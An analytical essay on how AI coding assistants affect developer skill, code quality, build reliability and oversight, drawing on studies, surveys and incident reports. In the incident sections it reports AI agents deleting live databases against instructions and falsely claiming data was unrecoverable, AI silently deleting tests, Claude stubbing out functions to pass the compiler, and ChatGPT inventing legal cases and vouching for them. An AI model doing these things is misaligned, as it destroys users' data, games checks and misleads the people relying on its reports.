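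In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed between the two periods can look like an effect of the AI. The second group of patients was somewhat younger, included more men and received sedation more often. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which strongly affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the fall remained. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can greatly affect what they find. If the clinics were busier in the second period, for example, doctors might have hurried and missed more adenomas whether or not AI had been introduced.

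Data from comparable clinics that never introduced AI would have helped separate its effect from other changes. If their detection rate had also fallen over the same months, from 28% to 24%, AI could account for only about two of the six points. The Polish clinics did take part in a randomised trial, but it assigned AI to patients by date. All of the doctors had used the system by then, so the trial could not compare doctors who had used AI with doctors who had not. A trial that introduced the system at randomly chosen clinics and tested unassisted detection at all of them would provide much better evidence of whether using AI weakens skill.

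If the loss of skill is real, it could also make AI look more useful than it is. Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for earlier trials, in which AI increased detection by about eight percentage points on average. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI, 30% with it, and 22% without it once they are used to it. A trial that compares their examinations with and without AI would show a benefit of eight points, although detection is only two points higher than before they had AI. Zhou finds this explanation of the trial results hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

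### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of deskilling only in the Polish study. The closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find it. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

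| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither these doctors nor the experienced ones were significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The Polish study estimated that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval ran from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely for them.

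The two studies could still both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade after people stop using AI. The studies also used different measures. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly small growths, a study that counted only larger polyps might not detect the same problem. As in any before-and-after comparison, the Norwegian doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice during the study, offsetting some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unassisted detection after AI arrived.

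### Whether the lost skill still matters

The case for not worrying is that people give up skills whenever a tool makes them unnecessary. Goedecke argues that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, and that an engineer who refuses a much faster method in order to learn more is doing the job worse. Faster work may also teach more overall. A developer who learns 75% as much from each task but completes twice as many learns 1.5 times as much in total. Goedecke doesn't know whether this happens, and suspects that nothing fully replaces working through code by hand.

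In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group's quiz score was about 75% of the other group's, so they would have needed to complete roughly a third more tasks to learn as much. They were only about 9% faster, which is not enough to make up the difference. With a coding agent that finishes an hour's work in ten minutes, a developer could learn as much per hour as without it, even if they learned only a sixth as much per task. This assumes that each task teaches something new, which would not be true of building ten similar web pages.

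Those who think the skill still matters point to cases where the tool fails. Yao argues that losing a routine skill seems harmless only while AI is always available and reliable, because people need expertise to catch its errors on tasks it cannot do well. Shen and Tamkin make the same argument about debugging. Liu and colleagues give a different reason, which applies mainly to children. A calculator can add fractions, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra, so the loss extends to skills nobody meant to hand over to the tool.

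Better tools can compensate for weaker reviewers, up to a point. In the earlier checking example, as many errors got through with an unchecked tool that failed in 2% of tasks as with a checked tool that failed in 10%. If the failure rate fell from 10% to 2% and reviewers kept their skill, four-fifths fewer errors would get through. If they lost their skill entirely, as many errors would get through as before, and they would lose the whole benefit of the better tool. They would also depend on tests, backups or other people to catch the rare failure that does serious harm.

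Goedecke suggests that developers may need to set aside perhaps 20% of their time to study their code, much as doctors attend courses. Whether they would still produce more than they did without AI depends on how much time it saves. If AI lets them do twice as much per hour, they will produce 60% more even after spending a fifth of the week studying. If it cuts the time per task by only 20%, studying will use up the entire gain.

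## Records of AI use in real projects

If AI makes code harder to maintain, or makes developers worse at finding faults, the effects should eventually appear in the records of ordinary software projects. Programmers save their work in batches called commits, and the website GitHub holds the public commit histories of many open-source projects. Researchers can use these histories to follow projects for months, much longer than a typical trial lasts. However, such studies are observational, so researchers do not decide which projects use AI.

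### A burst of speed after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, the editor METR's developers mostly used in early 2025. Cursor users can keep a file of instructions for the AI inside the project, and the researchers treated the file's first appearance as the date of adoption. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects without such a file that used the same programming languages and had developed similarly in the preceding months.

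They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopting projects with the change in the comparison projects over the same months. The difference is the effect of adoption, as long as the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. For example, if warnings about the code rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 15% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be a rise of about 30% (1.50/1.15 ≈ 1.30).

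The table gives the average effects over the months after adoption. The confidence intervals are approximate and follow from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Change after adoption | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
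| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

Nearly all of the gain in speed came in the first two months. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as the method predicted they would without Cursor, but made only about 55% more commits. The typical commit therefore probably became much larger and harder to review. In the second month, projects made about 15% more commits than predicted, and after that neither measure was reliably higher. The extra warnings and complexity remained, so a team that judged Cursor after four weeks would have seen most of the benefit but little of the lasting harm.

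Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. A tool that takes 300 lines to do what a person would do in 100 looks three times as fast.

He and colleagues suspect that growing complexity slowed the projects down. But they estimate that cancelling out Cursor's effect on speed would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity, far more than they observed. They also think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Projects did keep adding code faster in months when developers were still editing the Cursor files. That fits the second explanation, though people are also more likely to edit such files when they are busy.

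The timing of adoption could explain part of the pattern too. A developer who is about to build a big new feature has a good reason to install a new tool, and the project would have grown quickly for a month or two even without it. The two groups of projects followed similar paths before adoption, but similar paths can't show what their developers were planning.

Some of the comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with the ordinary practice of 2024 and 2025, not with programming without AI. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company that requires a colleague to review every change might catch more of the problems. Still, the study found a lasting rise in complexity, a gradual change that Borg and colleagues' one-off trial could not have detected.

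### Whether more warnings mean more faults

Static analysis software inspects code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble. Many of its warnings concern things like unused variables, which do no harm when the program runs, and some are mistaken. He and colleagues therefore treat the number of warnings as an estimate of how much a team has to look into rather than a count of bugs.

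The tools also miss many real faults. Comparing two email fields is ordinary code, so the retailer's merging function would probably have produced no warning. A project could halve its warnings and still contain a fault that destroys its customers' records.

More code also brings more warnings, whoever writes it. To account for this, He and colleagues fitted a second model of how code size, warnings and complexity affect one another from month to month. In that model, doubling the code raised warnings by about 80%. After adjustment for size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings (the confidence interval ran from about 7% fewer to 6% more). Complexity was still about 9% higher, which suggests that developers using Cursor produced code that was somewhat harder to follow, as well as more of it.

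It is less clear how much of the original 30.3% comes from project size. He and colleagues list lines of code among the factors their main comparison adjusted for, so the 30.3% should already exclude much of the effect of size. The two models' results therefore seem inconsistent, and the safest conclusion is that Cursor left projects with more warnings in total, but not necessarily more per line. Sandoval and colleagues' trial in C had a similar result, with more flaws in total but about the same number per function.

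The total number of warnings matters to a team because somebody has to deal with each one. Smith (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the figure for the year before. With five times as many commits, the share that contain a fault would have to fall by 80% to keep the number of faulty commits the same. Many of the new commits may be small or trivial, but people's capacity to review code has surely not grown fivefold in a year.

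### Tracing problems to AI commits

He and colleagues could see that a project had adopted Cursor, but not which lines the AI wrote. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined individual commits. Some AI tools mark the commits they help make, for instance with a line naming the tool as a co-author. The researchers used these marks to collect 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as introduced if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed.

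The researchers found 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6.0% were correctness problems, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, and 4.7% were security problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems by hand and found that about 86% were real. If that rate holds for the rest, about 68,000 are false alarms.

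Only 9.1% of the commits introduced problems, and those commits averaged 17.5 problems each. About one commit in 180 introduced a correctness problem. At that rate, a developer who accepted 100 AI commits would have a 58% chance of seeing no correctness problems, even if static analysis flagged every one that occurred.

Some of the correctness problems would have been obvious to anyone who ran the affected line. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites, a commit by Devin used an undefined variable called "cache". The function crashed whenever someone called it, yet a maintainer didn't fix it for 42 days. Even a fault this obvious can go unnoticed for weeks if nobody uses that part of the program. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that would have let an attacker insert commands. The query would have worked properly for every honest user, and it stayed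 in the code for several weeks.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each problem remained in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% did.

| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Share surviving |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share does not fall steadily with age, possibly because developers remove most problems soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest. However, the older problems also came from different projects and earlier tools. The figure could be too high or too low. Deleting a whole file counts as removing its problems even if nobody knew about them, but developers have no reason to remove false alarms, so these may be more common among the problems that remain.

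The biggest limitation of Liu and colleagues' study is that it has no comparison with code that people wrote without AI. The AI tools would be doing better than people if people introduced problems in 12% of their commits and left 30% of those problems in place, but much worse if the human figures were 5% and 10%. The study is compatible with either case, so it can't show that AI code is worse than human code. Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving any trace, so supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI code. They also cite earlier research that found code smells lingering for a long time in software written by people.

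Comparing problems introduced with problems fixed only partly avoids this difficulty. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. However, growing projects tend to gain problems of every kind as code is added, so a team without AI might show the same imbalance.

Liu and colleagues also report that the number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026. That total would have risen even if the tools had been improving, because developers were making far more AI commits each month. It also counts an unused variable the same as a security hole.

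Studies of what developers accept have a different weakness. In research cited by He and colleagues, Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 sets of changes that people had made with Claude Code and submitted to open-source projects, which accepted 83.8% of them. This shows that maintainers found most of the work good enough to use, sometimes after revising it. But they decided before anyone knew how the changes would perform in use.

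Reviewers may also have too little time to judge what they accept. In one Anthropic project that Liu and colleagues describe, Claude added nearly 500,000 lines of code within a few weeks. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need nearly 1,000 hours, about half a working year, to read them once.

### Builds that fail before release

Many companies check every code change automatically with continuous integration, a service that builds the program, runs its tests and reports whether they passed. CircleCI sells such a service and publishes statistics on how its customers' projects fare. The most informative figure is the success rate on the "main branch", the shared version of the code from which a team releases its software.

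In February, CircleCI (2026) announced that the success rate on main branches had dropped to 70.8%, which it blamed on AI-generated code. The rate was the lowest in more than five years and far below the 90% CircleCI recommends. A team that made five changes a day would have had about three failures every two days, compared with one every two days at 90%. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13% longer than a year earlier.

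The success rate then rose to 76.7%, according to CircleCI's second-quarter update, also titled *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). That meant about a fifth fewer failures than at the low point, but the rate was still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), gave August results from more than 22 million automated runs in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*. It reported that success rates had recovered from their five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner.

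This counts against the idea that AI-written code must keep making projects harder to manage. Over these months, builds broke less often and were fixed faster, but we would expect the opposite if hidden complexity were building up everywhere. Better models, smaller changes and more experienced users could all have contributed. We can't separate these causes, because the statistics cover all of the customers' code and don't identify which parts came from AI.

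A success rate also measures something different from reliability. A failed build is a fault that the tests caught, so it usually does little harm. A team can lower its success rate by adding stricter tests that make its software safer, or raise it by deleting tests. Confident Commit reports that teams were running more checks per run as success rates rose, so weaker testing is a less likely explanation for the recovery. But a build can still pass when an agent's tests share its code's mistakes, and none of these figures includes faults that customers found after release.

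CircleCI also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its second-quarter update, the company argues that testing is the main obstacle to getting value from AI, introduces a new testing product, and claims that a team of 50 could save $700,000 or more a year by catching failures earlier. The success rates deserve more trust than the savings estimate because they come from automatic logs, but CircleCI chooses which figures to emphasise.

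The same records suggest that AI has made it easier to start work than to finish it. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the annual report published with the February figures, reports that the median team's activity rose 15% from the year before on feature branches, where developers try out changes, but fell 7% on the main branch. By August, typical daily activity had grown 40% since the start of the year on feature branches but only 17% on main, and the median project still ran about 1.7 checks a day on its main branch.

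Confident Commit explains the cost of unfinished work with a formula known as Little's law:

average time to finish a change = changes in progress / changes finished per unit of time

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes two weeks to complete each one. If AI lets the team work on 40 changes at once but the team still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks. Customers then wait twice as long, even though developers find it easy to start each change.

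CircleCI's evidence that some teams have escaped this problem is weaker. Its annual report highlighted a 26% rise in main-branch activity among the top 5% of teams. But Bowley noted in *More code, less delivery* that the average automated run in that group lasted six seconds, which is hardly enough time to build and test most programs, so some of these teams may be running many trivial jobs instead of delivering more software.

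### Whether users question finished work

People also miss more faults when they check the AI's output less carefully. Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of such checking in its AI Fluency Index, a study of 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in January. An AI model read each conversation and recorded whether the user did any of 11 things that Anthropic considers good practice, such as stating a clear goal or checking a fact.

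In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced a finished product such as an app, a document or a piece of code. The table shows the percentage-point differences between these conversations and the other 8,621.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude made a product |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result over several exchanges | +9.7 |
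| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People who received a product thus took more care over their instructions and less over evaluating the result. The drop in checking was small, at about four conversations in every 100 for facts. But Anthropic also found that, across the whole sample, users who refined their results were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, perhaps partly because longer conversations offer more chances to do so. Users who received a product refined more than others, so one might have expected them to question Claude's reasoning more often, but they did so less often.

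Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished, which fits the idea that they infer reliability from convenience. It also offers two innocent explanations. Facts may matter less in designing a web page than in analysing a legal question. People may also check a product where the study couldn't see, by running the code, trying out the app or showing the draft to a colleague. Running code is often a better check than asking Claude to defend its reasoning, so the lower figures could partly reflect a switch to a better method.

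Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, offer some evidence that checking continues outside the conversation. They surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 people answered both times. Most said that AI had reduced the time they spent writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards checking it. These are the engineers' own impressions, though, and METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be far from the measured time.

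The conversations also came from people who had chosen different tasks, so the comparison cannot show that receiving a product made anyone less careful. Anthropic could test this by randomly giving people either a polished document or rough notes containing the same answer and the same mistakes, then counting how many mistakes they found.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. The study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40%.

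Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which complicates the impression of growing complacency that the previous finding gives on its own. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, concluding from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

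Some of experienced users' extra interruptions may replace refusals of permission. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, but once they switch on automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. The rise in interruptions therefore does not show that experienced users supervise more overall. Not all interruptions were corrections, either. Anthropic attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In other cases, users had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

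The comparison between beginners and veterans has another weakness. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users, and they may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. People who had bad experiences may have quit long before then.

Giving up step-by-step approval may reduce safety only slightly if people were approving nearly everything anyway, as Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers suggests. Less intervention can also coincide with better results. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the tool was succeeding more often, it was reasonable for staff to step in less, at least for the failures they could recognise.

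The agent can help with supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Each question makes the agent a little less convenient, but a question about customers without an email address might have saved the retailer's records. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

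Interrupting works only when the user sees the problem in time. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds, and users have no reason to interrupt when a fault is silent. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions that interrupting the agent afterwards could not have undone. Claude made these classifications, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

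## Surveys, incident reports and accounts of success

Few developers fully trust the AI tools they use. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 for its report *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). It found that 90% used AI at work, but only 24% had a lot or a great deal of trust in the quality of its output, and 30% had little or none. If people checked AI's output as carefully as these answers suggest they should, its convenience would do little harm.

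### Doubting the code and accepting it anyway

For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, how they check AI-generated code. Only 25.0% thoroughly read every line before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The most common check, used by 73.3%, was to run the code and look at the output. Fewer used automated tests of individual parts (26.7%) or asked a colleague to review the code (20.7%). All but one respondent had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

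The 99.1% sounds damning, but it says almost nothing about how often the tools fail. Suppose a developer accepts 20 pieces of AI code a day for a year of 250 working days, and discovers a bug in one piece in 1,000. The chance of discovering at least one bug that year is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

A developer who discovered a bug in one in ten pieces of code would also answer yes, so a yes doesn't show whether the tool is excellent or terrible. The 25.0% figure concerns only whether people read code before running it, and some who run it first may read it closely before they release it.

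People who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53) and were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). Latif and colleagues point out that the same people gave all these answers at the same time, so a generally conscientious person might score well on every question even if careful reading hadn't prevented any bugs. Between 10% and 13% of people with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

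Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application and interviewed them, and some of the developers' explanations had little to do with trust. One accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for it, and planned to "fix the code later if there is any bug". A survey respondent came closer to inferring reliability from convenience. The AI had explained its change confidently and listed the unusual cases it claimed to handle, so the developer skimmed the change and merged it. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Both developers let unchecked code through, but only the second took a pleasant presentation as a sign of quality, so a count of people who skip checks overstates how many make that inference.

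The failures these developers described typically did not show up in a quick demonstration. In one case, an AI's fix silently disabled a program's check for invalid input. The program would still have accepted every valid entry, so it would have seemed to work for anyone who tried it in the ordinary way.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues, reports a similar link between confidence and effort among office workers outside programming. The 319 knowledge workers surveyed described 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work. They said they did less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in their own ability. Confidence may have made them careless, or they may have sensibly saved their effort for tasks the AI does badly. A survey of users cannot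 distinguish these explanations because it cannot establish whether the AI's answers were right.

### Better code and less stable releases

DORA also compared people who used AI heavily with similar people who used it less. It rates software delivery on two scales, throughput and instability. Throughput covers how often a team releases changes, how long each change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. Instability covers the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share made only to fix a problem users have run into.

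In DORA's 2024 survey, heavier AI use was associated with lower throughput and higher instability. In 2025 it was associated with higher throughput and better code quality, but still with higher instability. All the differences were small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation or less.

The finding on code quality is the weaker one. DORA's score for AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. Its measure of code quality is the respondent's own opinion of the code. People who trust AI's output presumably think better of code written with it, so the link between adoption and code quality may partly reflect that trust.

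That explanation does not work for instability, since people who trust AI would probably play down how often their releases fail rather than exaggerate it. The figures are still estimates from memory, and teams under pressure to release quickly may both use more AI and take less care. But the combination of results fits the idea that AI-assisted code looks good to the person writing it and causes some of its trouble after release.

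Instability is measured as a share of releases, so if a team also releases more often, its number of failures rises faster than that share. A team that makes 100 releases a month and has to repair 10% of them deals with ten failures. If AI raises the number of releases to 130 and the share to 12%, the team deals with about 16 failures, over 50% more. Each developer may well feel more productive while whoever is on call has more failures to handle.

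DORA's survey is also more than a year old, and 61% of its respondents had never used AI as an agent. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see throughput improve before instability fell, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. CircleCI's build success rates recovered during 2026, which is consistent with his expectation, although failed builds are caught before release and DORA measures failures after it.

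### How to read an outage survey

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in October, reported on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders. Of these, 81% said that in the previous six months their organisation's live software had suffered at least one outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools. A summary of the article made the much stronger claim that four in five organisations had had outages "as a result of AI code".

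The leaders' answer covered incidents as well as outages, so a page that loaded slowly for ten minutes might count. It also covered anything "linked to" AI tools, and when AI helps with much of a company's code, many of its incidents will have some link to AI whatever caused them. Suppose AI assists half of a company's changes and makes them neither safer nor riskier. If the company has three incidents in six months, each following a single change, the chance that at least one of them follows an AI-assisted change is

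1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

So a figure of 81% is compatible both with AI having no effect on outages and with AI causing most of them. A more useful survey would have asked how many incidents each company had, how many followed AI-assisted changes, and what share of all changes AI had assisted.

The respondents worked at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. Such companies make many changes, and their old systems contain undocumented assumptions that an AI tool could easily violate, so the result may not apply to a small firm with a simple website. Senior leaders are likely to hear about every serious outage, but they are less likely to know whether a person or an AI tool wrote the faulty line.

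Undo, which published the survey, sells debugging software, so it benefits if managers believe that AI code is hard to debug. Several of the survey's other findings support that belief. For instance, the leaders said that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Without a figure from before the engineers used AI, nobody can tell whether this is a change. METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own working time, so managers probably can't estimate other people's time to the nearest tenth of an hour.

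The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. The exact figure is not very reliable, but it is consistent with Latif and colleagues' survey of developers, in which 93.1% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they didn't understand. The two surveys are better evidence together than either is alone, because one was a vendor's survey of managers and the other was an academic survey of programmers in another country.

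### A deleted database and six invented cases

Incident reports can show how a particular failure went uncaught, which surveys leave out. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service for creating programs by chatting with an AI agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. By his account, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

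Replit was easy to use partly because Lemkin could write, test and run his application in one place, through one conversation. That arrangement also gave the agent editing his code access to real records. Software teams normally keep a separate copy of the database for development, so that mistakes there don't destroy anything of value. Lemkin's only protection was an instruction that the agent did not follow. After the incident, Replit said it would separate development and live databases automatically, which protects users even if the agent ignores their instructions.

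Nine months later, the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database and its backups in much the same way. Lemkin's failure was less severe only because a usable copy of his data had survived. If he had believed his agent's false report that no such copy existed, he might have lost the records permanently, so the report was potentially as damaging as the deletion.

Gene Kim, who co-wrote a book in favour of vibe coding, says in his foreword to DORA's report that he has seen or experienced AI silently deleting tests and even deleting production data. He still recommends working this way, with faster feedback and better training. People who have seen a severe failure can reasonably keep using a tool if the benefits are large and they have changed how they use it.

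In the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline used ChatGPT to do legal research in seconds. In 2023 they filed a document in a New York federal court that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

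Looking up each case in a legal database would have taken a few minutes, but the lawyer checked only by asking the tool that had made the mistake. A second answer from the same model is weak evidence because whatever led it to make up a case may also lead it to confirm that the case is real.

Courts are unusually good at exposing this kind of failure because the opposing side has the skill and a strong motive to look up every citation. The same invented case in a lawyer's private memo to a client might never be discovered. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and had collected several hundred by the end of 2025. His list shows that the failure happens repeatedly in many courts. But its growth could come from more lawyers using AI, more opponents checking citations or more judges writing about the problem,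 even if the tools were inventing cases less often.

The same is true of deleted databases. Ten reported deletions in a year would give a reported rate of one in a million if agents carried out ten million tasks on live systems that year, and one in 10,000 if they carried out 100,000. Nobody publishes the number of tasks, and the number of deletions includes only those that someone chose to make public. A well-documented incident does show that a particular safeguard was absent or did not work, and a company can check its own systems for that weakness without knowing the rate.

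### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Published successes are selected too, since companies seldom write about projects they abandoned. But a detailed account can show what a success depended on. One of the most detailed is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. He wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash.

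Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate them, and merged the result into Bun's main code after 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. The AI use would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he had good reason to present the project favourably. He still describes frankly what went wrong.

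| Check | What it caught |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors |
| AI reviewers | Faults in code that compiled, including memory errors |
| First full run of the tests | Failures in 972 of more than 4,000 test files |
| After merging | 19 known faults that the old version did not have |

The compiler's errors were easy to count and impossible to overlook, but Claude at first dealt with some of them by putting empty stand-ins in place of the functions that would not compile. The code then compiled but did not do its job. Sumner noticed that Claude was writing suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds, so he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

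When one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. They saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found that the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still using and would then free again. The code had compiled and looked plausible. This arrangement helps avoid the lawyer's mistake in *Mata*, because the reviewers had to look for faults without first reading the author's case for the code. But they were copies of the same model as the author, so they might miss the same faults.

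The tests were the most important safeguard. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. On one operating system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner waited until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and confirmed that Claude had not skipped or deleted any.

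If 1.4 million uses in a row had gone well, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 460,000. The rule doesn't apply here because the 1.4 million were checks, and Claude kept changing the code until they passed. The 19 faults that got through are a better guide to what the checks missed.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both carried out a step and checked that it had worked. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust removes the equivalent line from the version that users receive, so the step never happened there. The fault did not appear in the developers' test version. A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust code line by line could easily have approved it, since the lines matched.

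In another case, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which lowered the limit on how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. In a third case, Bun printed a stray "r" after the names of software packages. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 faults. But people tend to notice crashes and misprints, so the list may be missing some less noticeable ones.

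The new version fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version, so at least by count, the fixes clearly outweigh the 19 new faults. The team fixed some of the 128 bugs through further work that Rust made easier, so not all of the credit belongs to the translation.

After the new version passed its tests, Sumner's team put it through 11 rounds of automated security review before release and fed random input around the clock to the parts of Bun that read files, which led to about 15 more corrections. Anthropic began using it in Claude Code on 17 June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start. Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using the new version. Because Claude Code has so many users, the lack of complaints is strong evidence against frequent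 crashes, but much weaker evidence about rare or silent faults.

The project was fast, but it was not convenient in the way the retailer's merging function was. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445, and monitored the work for most of the 11 days. Unlike the retailer's developer, he also had an old version of the program that already did the right thing in most cases, so anyone could settle a dispute about what the new code should do by running the old code. A new function has no old version to check against, and a developer who forgets about customers without email addresses will also leave them out of the tests.

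### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub used Copilot to move the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that the company could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. Like Sumner, he was describing a success with a product his company sells.

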